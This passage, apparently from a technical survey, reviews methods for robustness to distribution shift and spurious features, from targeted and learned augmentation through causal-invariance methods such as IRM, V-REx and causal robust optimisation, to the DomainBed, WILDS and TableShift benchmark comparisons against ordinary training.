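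Qu and Xie suggest an explanation based on how similar images become after the generic alterations used in pretraining. In theory, pretraining transfers well if images that differ in both class and domain resemble each other less than images that differ in only one of these. They trained classifiers to tell groups of altered images apart and used the error to estimate resemblance. The condition held for the tumour patches. It failed narrowly on iWildCam, where the error was 0.076 for images that differed in both species and camera, and 0.071 for images of different species from the same camera. Such a small difference only weakly supports the explanation.

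They also give a general procedure for designing a targeted augmentation, which their astronomy example illustrates.

1. Find a feature on which the old and new domains differ. For the astronomical objects this is redshift, the stretching of light from distant sources, which increases with distance.
2. Estimate which values the feature should take. For an object with redshift z, the program draws a new value between 0.95z and the smaller of 1.5(1 + z) − 1 and 5z. An object at 0.2 can therefore move to anywhere between 0.19 and 0.8.
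3. Work out what the example would have looked like with the new value. The program fits a smooth curve to the object's brightness, stretches its times and wavelengths as physics requires, and adjusts the brightness for the new distance.
4. Train on the result with the original label.

A supernova's type does not depend on its distance, so an augmentation that simulates a different distance keeps the label correct. Without pretraining, however, this augmentation lowered accuracy on nearby objects from 71.6% to 68.8%.

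### Using the model's own sensitivity

The laws of redshift are unusually good domain knowledge. For most tasks, someone has to work out which features mislead a model and then build a tool to change them, so researchers have tried to get this knowledge from trained models instead.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *D-GAP*, require no description of the misleading features. Their method relies on the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Phase carries most of the information about outlines, while amplitude carries much of the general appearance. For each labelled image, the program does the following:

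1. It measures how much the classifier's loss would change if each wave's amplitude changed slightly.
2. It turns this sensitivity into a mixing share. After standardising, a wave with average sensitivity gets a share of 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation above average gets 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73.
3. It replaces that share of the amplitude with the amplitude from an unlabelled image of the new domain and keeps the original phase.
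4. It blends the result with a simple pixel-by-pixel mixture of the two images, which restores some fine detail.

On comparable networks, the scores were close to or above those of the hand-designed augmentations:

| Method | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted augmentation (Gao and colleagues) | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |
| Connect Later (Qu and Xie) | 36.9 | 94.9 | – |
| D-GAP (Wang and colleagues) | 36.8 | 96.4 | 40.7 |
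| CLIP with targeted augmentation (Gao and colleagues) | 45.5 | 97.1 | – |

D-GAP had an advantage over the original targeted augmentation because it used unlabelled images from the new domain. A team about to install its program at a known hospital may have such images, but one that sells the program to any hospital will not. On iWildCam, D-GAP and Connect Later are effectively tied.

The gradients account for only part of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues replaced them with a fixed rule that mixed the low frequencies, the scores were 36.0, 96.1 and 38.4. Mixing only pixels lowered accuracy on the tumour patches from 91.4% to 69.8%, presumably because blending two tissues blurs the cells that the label depends on.

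The main weakness is that a high gradient shows only that the classifier is sensitive to a frequency, which may not be misleading. A classifier that relied on the shapes of cells would also be sensitive to the frequencies that encode those shapes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and checked whether sensitive frequencies were more alike within a domain or within a class. On galaxy pictures, the most sensitive tenth of frequencies overlapped by 0.555 for images with the same domain and different classes, and by 0.545 for images with the same class and different domains. So these frequencies contain some information about the domain, but the difference is tiny.

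### Finding the background automatically

When people already know that the background misleads a model, they still have to separate it from the object. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, reduced this work to labelling a few hundred pictures. For Waterbirds, people mark which squares of a coarse grid contain the bird in 287 training pictures. A detector trained on these labels finds the birds in the remaining pictures. A second network fills in the background where each bird was removed, and the program randomly resizes, shifts and rotates each bird and pastes it onto another picture's background.

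Roder and Schweighofer's hardest test removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training data. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 33.4% with ERM. Adding strong generic augmentation, which blended pictures and changed their colours, reduced it to 15.9%. They suspect that these changes made the classifier rely even more on the background. Background swapping reached 92.2%, while the best competing method, which used detailed outlines of the birds, reached 79.1%.

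Detector errors can undo much of this benefit. In one experiment, accuracy dropped sharply when the labels marked a square as bird only if the bird filled it. Labels that marked every square containing any part of the bird did little harm. This is probably because a wing that the detector misses stays in the "background", and the program may paste a bird of the other class on top of it. On generated vehicle pictures, worst-group accuracy was 87.2% with the learned detector and 90.1% with exact outlines.

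Even with a perfect detector, swapping backgrounds without regard to habitat relies on the assumption that the background is useless. This assumption holds for Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto unrelated scenes. For real wildlife, Gao and colleagues' results suggest that such swaps lose some accuracy.

### Asking a vision-language model what matters

Knowing what is relevant can take the place of knowing what is misleading. Feng, Liao and Lin (2026), in *Rank2Replace*, ask a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, to judge each part of an image. One network first divides the image into seven parts, which may be objects, pieces of objects or background. The vision-language model ranks the parts by how much evidence they give for the task, without seeing the label. During training, the program keeps the top-ranked part and replaces the other six with the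 parts of the same rank from another image. The label stays the same. (The program swaps numerical representations of the parts, so it never has to draw a realistic picture.)

Accuracy on the worst group, averaged over four datasets, rose from 47.8% to 55.5% when a small classifier received the parts in ranked order, and to 65.3% when the program also replaced the lower-ranked ones. Adding invariant risk minimisation raised it to 72.7%. Ranking the parts at random or by size gave much lower accuracy, so the gains depended on the model's ranking. Replacing the low-ranked parts also worked far better than blanking them out during training only.

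People still supply some knowledge by writing the task description and relevance criteria. The vision-language model also introduces errors. When it classified the full images directly, its accuracy on the worst group was only 63.7%, slightly below that of the small classifier trained with its rankings. One version of the small classifier needs the rankings only during training and then runs more than 50 times as fast as the vision-language model.

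Keeping a single part is risky when the evidence is spread over several. Feng and colleagues tried sometimes keeping lower-ranked parts, with probabilities based on the model's relevance scores. This improved worst-group accuracy by 0.6 to 2.6 points but reduced average accuracy by 1.8 to 2.6 points. On CelebA's blond-hair task, the method reached only 60.9% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 84.1% for a method that retrains a network's last layer on balanced data, possibly because a part showing someone's hair often also shows other, misleading features of the person, and swapping whole parts can't separate them.

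### Edits to written answers

The same approach can work for text, which has no background to cut out, by using a list of qualities instead. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, which scores each answer. The reward model learns from pairs of answers with the better one labeled. If the better answers tend to be longer, it may learn to reward length.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that doesn't require anyone to list such false cues. A language model names the attributes that should determine quality, such as accuracy and relevance, and Crome then makes two kinds of training pair.

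- For a *causal pair*, the language model rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse. It might add a factual error to an answer about vaccines, and the label then favours the original.
- For a *neutral pair*, the program attaches two answers to an unrelated question, such as how to bake bread, and labels them as a tie.

The neutral pairs correct a side effect of the rewriting. A more accurate answer may also come out longer, so the causal pairs alone could strengthen the preference for length. When the same two answers appear under the bread question, neither is relevant, and the reward model should not prefer the longer one. If Δ is the difference between their scores and σ is the logistic function, the loss for a tie is

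**−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].**

It is smallest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, a model based on Gemma-2-9B scored 81.2% with ordinary training. RRM, an earlier method that also uses mismatched questions and answers, scored 82.5%, and Crome scored 87.8%. Most of the improvement over RRM came from questions about safety (74.7% to 87.1%) and reasoning (87.3% to 94.4%). Crome also did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that leave the meaning unchanged. Part of the benefit depends on the language model that writes the edits. When a weaker model wrote them, Crome scored 85.2% on RewardBench.

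Srivastava and colleagues also tested neutral pairs made by paraphrasing an answer. These scored lower on RewardBench than the mismatched questions, and the researchers point out that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, which makes the tie label false. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that each edit changes one attribute and leaves everything else, including the false cues, unchanged. Real rewrites don't meet this condition, since making an answer clearer often changes its length.

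Crome also did worse than RRM on some tests. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base, its accuracy on difficult chat questions was 61.7%, compared with 64.8% for RRM. An incomplete list of attributes is one possible source of error. If the language model leaves out something that people value, such as a considerate tone, no causal pair will train the reward model to favor it. The neutral pairs may even train the reward model to ignore tone, because a considerate answer and a rude one would be labeled a tie.

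## Learning invariant features from several environments

All the augmentations described so far depend on a person or another model to specify what may change in an example. Advocates of causal invariance think the training data often already contain this information. When the data come from several hospitals, the differences between them are changes that really happened, so nobody has to invent any. A feature whose link to the label is the same at every hospital in the training data is safer to rely on at a new hospital than one whose link varies.

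Arjovsky and colleagues object that ordinary practice discards information about where the data came from. The digits in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of the dataset mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be alike. After this mixing, nobody can see which links between features and labels vary from one source to another. The methods in this section are meant to discover unknown invariances, whereas augmentation enforces one that is already known.

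### Testing every set of features

The most direct approach is to test which features have a stable relation to the label. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed a method for data in which each column is a meaningful variable, such as the activity of a gene. They mostly work with the linear model

**Y = μ + γ · X + ε,**

where μ is a constant, only the direct causes of Y have non-zero coefficients in γ, and the noise ε is independent of those causes. The coefficients and the distribution of the noise must be the same in every domain, but the features X may have any distribution. This holds if the domains differ through interventions on variables other than Y and no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes. *Invariant causal prediction* then works as follows:

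1. Take a subset of the features, starting with the empty one.
2. Test whether a single regression on those features fits every domain, with the same distribution of errors in each.
3. Discard the subset if the test rejects this.
4. Repeat for every subset, and return only the features that appear in all the survivors.

The last step makes the method cautious because the true set of direct causes should pass the test, and if it does, any feature common to all the sets that pass must be a direct cause. If the tests wrongly reject a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% probability that every feature the method returns is a direct cause. The researcher doesn't need to know which variables the interventions changed.

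For example, Peters and colleagues looked at experiments in which biologists had switched off genes in yeast. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied much more in these experiments than in ordinary cells, so the empty set failed the test. Among samples where a second gene, YPL273W, was similarly active, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing that gene passed.

The coloured digits show how conservative the method can be. Their label is yes-or-no, so instead of regression errors, the table gives the probability that the label matches the one indicated by the features.

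| Features | First training domain | Second training domain | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | Yes |
| Colour | 90% | 80% | No |
| Shape and colour, when they agree | 96% | 92% | No |

The remaining sets are the empty set and shape, which have no feature in common, so the method returns nothing. We can tell from the two domains that colour is unstable, but not that shape matters, because label 1 is equally common in both. Suppose a third domain had 70% of its digits between 5 and 9. Label 1 would make up 60% of the images there (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25), so the empty set would fail and the method would return shape.

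In simulations with ten causes and ten effects of the label, Arjovsky and colleagues found that invariant causal prediction rejected most of the features, including true causes. The method also requires a lot of computation, because it tests subsets of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. It is of little use for photographs because individual pixels don't cause anything of interest.

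### One classifier for every domain

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) replaces the search over subsets with the training of a network. The network has a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues require that

**the same w has the lowest possible loss on top of Φ in every training domain.**

Among the pairs of Φ and w that meet this requirement, IRM selects the one with the lowest total loss.

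They illustrate the idea with three variables. A cause X₁ has variance σ², the label is Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ², and an effect is X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1. One training domain has σ² = 10 and the other has σ² = 20. The best coefficients for predicting Y are:

| Features used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

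Only the regression on the cause, X₁, has the same coefficient in both domains. ERM uses both features and relies mainly on X₂, so its predictions become useless if an intervention in a new domain sets X₂ to a million. Invariant causal prediction would reject even X₁, because the variance of the errors doubles between the domains. IRM accepts X₁ because it requires only the best coefficient to stay the same.

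Minimising the error in the worst training domain, a common alternative, doesn't solve the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, ERM with some weighting of the domains would give the same solution. In the example, every choice of weights leaves a large coefficient on X₂.

#### Why the penalty contains a gradient

IRM's requirement is hard to use in training because every change to Φ requires finding the best classifier in each domain again. Penalising the distance between w and the best classifier in each domain is an obvious shortcut, but this penalty behaves badly. Suppose the representation multiplies X₂ by a number c. When c is small, the best classifier multiplies the result by a large number to compensate, so the penalty grows without limit as c approaches zero and disappears only when c is exactly zero. A very large c makes the penalty small, even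 though the model still uses X₂.

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let Φ produce the whole prediction and fix w at the number 1. If multiplying the output by 1.01 or 0.99 would lower the loss in some domain, then w = 1 isn't optimal there. The gradient of the loss with respect to w measures this. It is zero when no small rescaling helps, and for the usual convex losses this means that no other value of w would be better. The practical objective is

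**sum over domains e of: Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rₑ(w · Φ)‖², with the gradient taken at w = 1.**

Rₑ is the average loss, or *risk*, in domain e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training keeps w fixed and uses the gradient with respect to w only to check whether the current output is already right for each domain.

On the coloured digits, suppose a model gives a probability of 85% to the label that the colour suggests, which is correct on average. Its output before conversion to a probability is log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73. With the usual logistic loss, the gradient is this output times the difference between the stated probability and the true frequency:

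- first domain: 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) ≈ −0.087
- second domain: 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) ≈ 0.087

The model is underconfident in the first domain and overconfident in the second, so no single rescaling can correct both. Its squared gradients add up to 0.015. A model that assigns 75% probability to the label suggested by the shape is correctly calibrated in both domains, so its gradients are zero.

| Rule | Loss in the two domains | Total loss | Penalty | Total with λ = 100 |
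|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, with 85% confidence | 0.34 and 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.015 | 2.35 |
| Shape, with 75% confidence | 0.56 and 0.56 | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Always 50% | 0.69 and 0.69 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

The model that uses colour has the lowest total without the penalty, but the model that uses shape has the lowest total when λ = 100. The penalty is the same for the shape model and a model that always answers 50%, so the choice between them depends on the ordinary loss. At any finite λ, the best model still gives colour a little weight, because a small weight lowers the ordinary loss in proportion to its size but raises the penalty only in proportion to its square.

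In the original 2019 experiments, IRM scored 70.8% on the training domains and 66.9% on the test domain, where the colours are reversed. ERM scored 17.1% on the test domain. IRM learned to rely mostly on shape using only the difference between the two training domains, where colour matched the label 90% and 80% of the time. Its predictions were not perfectly invariant, especially when the network was very confident. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that too few images produced such confident predictions to estimate the differences. Other researchers have since proved that IRM's penalty can fail to remove variant features even in simple cases.

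### Equal risk in every domain

The table also suggests a simpler test. The colour rule has a loss of 0.34 in one domain and 0.51 in the other, while the shape rule does equally well in both. Krueger and colleagues proposed *risk extrapolation* (REx) in 2021, and its most common version, V-REx, minimises

**average risk + β · variance of the risk across domains,**

where β sets the strength of the penalty. For the colour rule, the variance is ((0.51 − 0.34)/2)², or about 0.0075. For the shape rule, it is zero.

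The name comes from the idea that differences between training domains show how the data can change, and that a new domain may differ further in the same direction. The colour rule's loss rises by 0.17 when colour's agreement with the label falls from 90% to 80%. If the agreement fell to 10% and the loss kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 1.72, much worse than the 0.69 from always answering 50%. For a rule with equal losses in the training domains, the same extrapolation gives no increase.

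Equal risk is a stricter condition than IRM's in one respect, because even the correct predictor can have higher risk in a noisier domain. In the example with X₁ and X₂, predicting from the cause gives an average squared error of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. The variance of the risk is 25, so V-REx penalises the correct predictor, while IRM's penalty for it is zero. The same problem could arise if one hospital's slides were blurrier than another's.

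### The same object in different domains

*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2021) compares representations instead of losses. Two pictures of the same object from different domains should differ only in what the domain contributes, so a good representation would be the same for both. A laboratory that scans each slide on two machines has such pairs already. Training then minimises

**classification loss + λ · average distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x′),**

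where x and x′ show the same object in different domains. The penalty resembles the one in RICE, but the pairs are real images, so nobody has to design a transformation.

Most datasets have no such pairs, so the paper's method, MatchDG, constructs approximate ones:

1. Pair each image with a random image of the same class from another domain.
2. Train the representation so that paired images are close together and images of different classes are far apart.
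3. Pair each image again, this time with the image of the same class in another domain whose representation is nearest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then train the classifier with the final pairs.

Pairing individual images lets the program match an early tumour with another early one. Making the overall distribution of representations the same in every domain, perhaps separately for each class, would be easier, but it can erase real differences, such as the different cancer stages at the Camelyon17 hospitals.

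#### Choosing what should stay the same

These methods and their relatives ask for different things to stay constant between domains. On the coloured digits, the conditions have these results:

| What must be the same in both training domains | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the feature | Yes | Yes |
| Distribution of the feature for a given label | Yes | No |
| Distribution of the label for a given feature value | Yes | No |

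The condition in the top row doesn't exclude colour here, because half of the digits are red in both domains, but the other two conditions do. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the condition in the middle row could work as well as IRM's on this dataset, but would fail if the mix of digits changed between domains.

The right condition depends on the causal structure, which people often don't know. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) introduces SaCRL, a method that selects a condition from the data. SaCRL measures how far the current representation violates each of the three conditions. It then gives condition k a weight proportional to exp(−βVₖ), where Vₖ is the violation and a larger β shifts more weight to the condition with the smallest violation. With violations of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.20 and β = 20, the weights are 0.81, 0.16 and 0.02. SaCRL penalises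 violations according to these weights and raises β during training, so it gradually settles on one condition.

Behnam and Wang tested whether SaCRL selects the right condition by simulating data from three published causal networks with known structure. It selected the right one in 75% to 95% of runs on five simulated tasks.

Behnam and Wang also report that SaCRL had the highest accuracy of the methods they compared on Colored MNIST, at 45.2%, against 27.2% for ERM, 24.3% for V-REx and 21.3% for IRM. This is still below the 50% that guessing would score. SaCRL selected the condition in the middle row of the table in 92% of runs, a choice they count as correct, but shape satisfies all three conditions, so this dataset can't show which one is right. Another method that always enforces the middle condition scored only 10.3%, so choosing a suitable condition isn't enough to ensure good accuracy.

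The results on photographs and drawings look better. On top of a frozen pretrained network, SaCRL averaged 64.3% on PACS, against 62.2% for ERM. It also averaged 78.7% against 74.3% on VLCS (photographs from four collections) and 59.6% against 56.5% on OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles). However, Behnam and Wang chose the penalty's strength by accuracy on the test domain, which a real user could not do. In the one test where they trained the whole network, with photographs as the new domain, SaCRL scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%.

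### Splitting an input and recombining the parts

Other methods divide each input into a part that should determine the label and a part that may mislead the model. They then combine the first part of one example with the second part of another. Several were designed for graphs, such as molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges.

A common test uses artificial graphs. Each consists of a small motif, such as a ring, which determines the label, and a larger base, such as a tree or a ladder. In the training data, each motif usually comes with a particular base. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a method called DIR:

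1. A network scores every edge of a graph. The highest-scoring edges form the invariant part and the rest form the variant part.
2. The program combines the prediction from each invariant part with predictions from the variant parts of other graphs. The label is that of the graph that supplied the invariant part.
3. It calculates the loss separately for each variant part, and minimises the average of these losses plus λ times their variance.
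4. After training, the model makes predictions from the invariant part alone.

The objective has the same form as V-REx, but the domains are artificial, one for each variant part that the program swaps in.

GREA, from *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations* (2022), selects nodes instead of edges. It trains the model to predict a graph's label from the selected part alone, and also from that part combined with the rest of another graph. It represents each part as a list of numbers and adds the two lists, which avoids the need to build a chemically sensible molecule from the two parts.

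Suppose there are three motifs and three bases, and the base indicates the right motif in 90% of the training graphs. After random recombination, the base does so in only a third, which is no better than guessing.

These methods are also data augmentation. They alter training examples and keep the labels, as pasting an animal onto a new background does, but a network determines what counts as background. They therefore have to meet the same conditions as any other augmentation, and those conditions are harder to check when the altered example is a list of numbers than when it is a picture.

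#### A wrong split

Recombination alone doesn't ensure that the network finds the right split. On the graphs, the motif determines the label exactly, so a network that keeps the motif has a lower loss than one that keeps the base. The coloured digits are less convenient:

| Part kept | Part swapped at random | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Shape | 85% | 10% |
| Shape | Colour | 75% | 75% |

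A program that chose the split by its accuracy on the pooled, recombined data would keep the colour, and the swapping would then destroy the shape cue. To detect that colour is unreliable, it would have to compare the real training domains, as IRM and V-REx do.

#### Recombining features of images

For images, the vision-language model in Feng and colleagues' method decided which parts to keep. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) instead relies on the speed of learning. It trains two networks side by side. The first concentrates on examples that are easy to fit, so it tends to pick up simple misleading cues. The second gives each example the weight

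**loss of the first network / (loss of the first network + loss of the second).**

An unusual image with losses of 2.0 and 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8, while a typical image with losses of 0.1 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.25. The second network therefore learns mostly from images in which the easy cue is wrong. Later in training, the program swaps the first network's features between images but leaves each image's label and its features from the second network unchanged.

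This method needs no domain labels, but it assumes that the misleading feature is easier to learn than the useful one. That is plausible when the misleading feature is a digit's colour. If the useful feature is easier to learn, the method may swap the wrong features.

### Training on the worst plausible domain

A causal diagram can limit which new domains a program should prepare for. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) uses a diagram that also marks which mechanisms may differ between domains, and all other mechanisms must stay the same.

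In one example, the reliable features are not the causes of the label. The label Y depends on ten observed causes and a hidden one, which also affects a variable W. The mechanism that produces W changes between domains. Another variable, Z, is an effect of Y and nearly always equals it, and Z's mechanism is the same in every domain. The table gives the error rates of three rules.

| Features used | First training domain | Second training domain | New domain |
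|---|---|---|---|
| Observed causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Observed causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Using only direct causes is safe but wasteful here, since a stable effect predicts the label much better.

Data and a diagram often can't determine exactly how well a classifier will do in a new domain, but they can limit how badly it will do. *Partial transportability* means calculating such a limit. The program considers every causal model that fits the diagram and reproduces the training data, and looks for the one in which the classifier has the highest error. *Causal robust optimisation* (CRO) uses this to train a classifier:

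1. Start with any classifier.
2. Find the plausible new domain where it does worst, and generate data from that domain.
3. Retrain the classifier to minimise its highest error over all the domains generated so far.
4. Repeat until the highest error stops rising.

For the coloured digits, the diagram allows only the colour mechanism to change. The program first generated a domain in which green digits almost always had label 1, and the retrained classifier relied on colour. The program then generated a domain with the opposite pattern. No rule based on colour could predict well in both domains, so the next classifier used shape. Its worst-case error was about 25%, the lowest possible, compared with 65% for IRM and 95% for ERM.

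Jalaldoust and colleagues say that these figures are not directly comparable, because only CRO had the diagram. The diagram identifies colour as the suspect feature, which an engineer must also know to repaint the digits. CRO is useful mainly because it works out from that knowledge which artificial domains to generate.

#### Replacing the diagram with a hidden variable

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, adapt CRO to pretrained networks and drop the detailed diagram. They assume that a hidden variable U influences both the input and the label, and write the prediction in any domain as

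**P(y | x) = sum over u of P(u | x) · P(y | x, u).**

The first factor may change between domains, but the second must not. In the paper's example, x is a moral question, y is a person's answer and u is the person's values. Suppose 90% of people who judge actions by their outcomes would approve of a risky drug trial, and 20% of other people would. In a panel where 80% of members judge by outcomes, 76% approve (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2). In a panel where only 20% do, 34% approve. The relation between question and answer differs between the panels, even though each kind of person answers the same way in both.

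Training data determine the sum but not the two factors, so many pairs of factors fit equally well. The program searches among these pairs for new domains in which the current classifier would do badly. It creates the domains with *representation transplants*, which alter the part of the pretrained features that carries information about U and preserve the part that predicts the label once U is known. Transplants also recombine learned features, but the program searches for harmful combinations instead of swapping features at random.

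On Colored MNIST, CRO scored 76.0% in the domain with reversed colours, about what classifying by shape alone achieves. ERM, IRM, V-REx and 11 other methods scored between 9.8% and 10.5%. IRM's score is far below the 66.9% reported for it in 2019. Every method's settings were chosen by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, which favours networks that use colour. CRO's settings were chosen the same way, and its result is the strongest recent one on this dataset.

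CRO needs enough feature dimensions to keep the two kinds of information apart. It worked when U occupied up to 113 of the network's 128 dimensions, but when U occupied all 128, the error rose to about 90%, presumably because none were left for the stable part.

The results on realistic images were mixed:

| Method | OfficeHome | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.5 | 85.5 |
| IRM | 64.3 | 83.5 |
| Best other method | 68.7 | 86.3 |
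| CRO | 69.3 | 84.6 |

CRO's lead on OfficeHome may not come entirely from its training method, because it started from a network pretrained with AugMix, while the other figures come from runs published in 2021. On PACS, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suspect that the assumption of a stable second factor is only roughly true, because drawing style can affect which category an outline suggests. They also assume that a transplant always produces features that could occur in the new domain, which nobody can check without data from that domain.

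### Using unlabelled data when the label's mechanism changes

Sometimes even the way the causes produce the label changes. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, show that prediction is still possible if some effect of the label has a stable mechanism and the new domain supplies unlabelled data. They require only that

**P(Y = y | x) = ρ_y(x, ψₑ(x)),**

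where the function ρ_y is the same in every domain. The function ψₑ may change, but one can estimate it without labels.

For example, suppose that a blood marker averages 10 in patients with a disease and 4 in healthy people of the same age, at every hospital. A new hospital has measured the marker but has no diagnoses, and its patients of that age average 5.5. If a proportion p of them have the disease, then

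**10p + 4(1 − p) = 5.5,**

so p is 25%. The averages of 10 and 4 come from the old hospitals and belong to ρ, while the 5.5 comes from the new one and is ψ. The calculation works even if age has a completely different effect on the disease at the new hospital.

The two averages must differ, or the marker provides no information about the disease. With more than two classes, the number of stable effects needed is generally one fewer than the number of classes. Because the suitable variables aren't known in advance, the program tries different combinations and scores each by its estimated error in the new domain, plus a penalty if the supposedly stable effect behaves differently in different training domains.

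In two-class simulations, Goddard and Xiang drew each cause's influence on the label from between 1 and 2 in training and between −4 and 0 in the new domain, so causes that had counted in favour of a class now counted against it. Their method was about 95% accurate, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. A method that looks for a fully stable relation averaged about 50%, because it seldom found one and otherwise guessed. The simulated data always included a stable effect, so these results measure the method's performance when its main assumption holds.

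Goddard and Xiang also used a light tunnel, a tabletop device in which light from an LED passes through polarising filters to sensors. The task was to classify the green part of the light as weak, medium or strong. The three domains differed in the range of brightness, and each served once as the new domain. The neural-network version of their method had the highest accuracy in all three cases. Logistic regression and an ordinary neural network averaged at most 50%, and only about 25% when the medium range was new. Unlike Goddard and Xiang's method, these two did not use unlabelled measurements from the new domain, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the causal assumptions rather than the additional data.

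## The case for ordinary training on all features

Specialised methods nearly always beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in the papers that introduce them. Sceptics suspect that much of this advantage comes from unequal comparisons, because researchers have more reason to tune their new method carefully than to tune the baseline. They advise training a model by ERM on all available features, tuning it well, and putting any remaining effort into collecting more varied data.

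### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared the methods under equal conditions. Its software, DomainBed, contains ERM and eight specialised training methods, including IRM and several that make the distribution of features similar in every domain. Its seven image datasets are the coloured digits, a set of rotated digits, PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita (animals photographed by wildlife cameras) and DomainNet (objects in photographs, sketches and other styles).

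The study treated each domain in turn as the new one. For each method and each new domain, it tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. It then repeated the whole process three times with fresh random choices, because one method can beat another by luck in the search for settings. The experiments required training 45,900 networks.

With settings chosen on held-out data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on new domains, compared with 67.2% for the best method and 66.0% for IRM. ERM also beat the best results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could find in earlier papers, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% to 65.5% on OfficeHome. They suspect this was because of a larger network (ResNet-50), careful tuning and strong augmentation. On all but the digit datasets, all nine methods trained with random crops, flips and colour changes, so ERM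 here already includes some generic augmentation.

They don't claim the earlier papers were wrong, since the other methods might also improve with better networks and tuning. But when they gave every method these improvements, none beat ERM's average by more than a point.

### Why model selection decides the ranking

Somebody has to choose between models trained with different settings, usually without any labelled data from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of doing this:

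- *Training-domain validation* picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* leaves out each training domain in turn, trains on the rest, and picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the domains left out. A final model then trains on all of them.
- *Test-domain validation* picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the new domain. This is cheating in a real comparison, but it shows whether a method produced a good model at all.

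The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Selection | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test-domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Most of the results on the coloured digits follow from how often colour agrees with the label in the training data. When the domain with reversed colours is one of the two training domains, colour agrees with the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled data, so a network learns shape and scores about 75%. When the reversed domain is the test domain, the network relies on colour and scores about 10%. The average over the three possible test domains (75, 75 and 10) is 53%, close to what both methods scored with training-domain validation.

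A model that always used shape would average 75% accuracy, and IRM came fairly close when its settings were chosen using the test data. So IRM did produce models that relied mostly on shape, but training-domain validation selected models that used colour instead.

Choosing settings by leaving out one training domain at a time was even worse. If the training domains are the reversed one and the one where colour is right 80% of the time, a network trained on either learns its colour rule and scores 10% or 20% on the other. Settings that hardly train the network look best, because it guesses and scores 50%. Guessing in two cases and following colour in the third would average 37%, roughly what both methods scored.

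IRM's small overall lead with test-domain validation comes entirely from the coloured digits. On the other six datasets, ERM averaged about 71% and IRM about 69%. The choice of settings can matter more than the choice of method. On Terra Incognita, test-domain validation raised ERM's accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7%, while the best specialised method with training-domain validation reached 49.3%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless its inventors say how to choose its settings.

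### Later benchmarks

DomainBed's creators acknowledge that its datasets are somewhat artificial, because anyone who needed to classify cartoons would label a few cartoons. But Koh and colleagues found that IRM generally did no better than ERM on the more realistic shifts in WILDS either. Augmentations designed for particular WILDS datasets did later outperform ERM.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks that use tables of numbers and categories. One task is to predict whether a hospital will readmit a patient with diabetes within 30 days, when the patients tested arrived by a different route from those in the training data. Ten of the tasks have more than one training domain, which methods such as IRM and risk extrapolation (V-REx) require. No method consistently beat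 the standard ones, such as *gradient-boosted trees*, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees.

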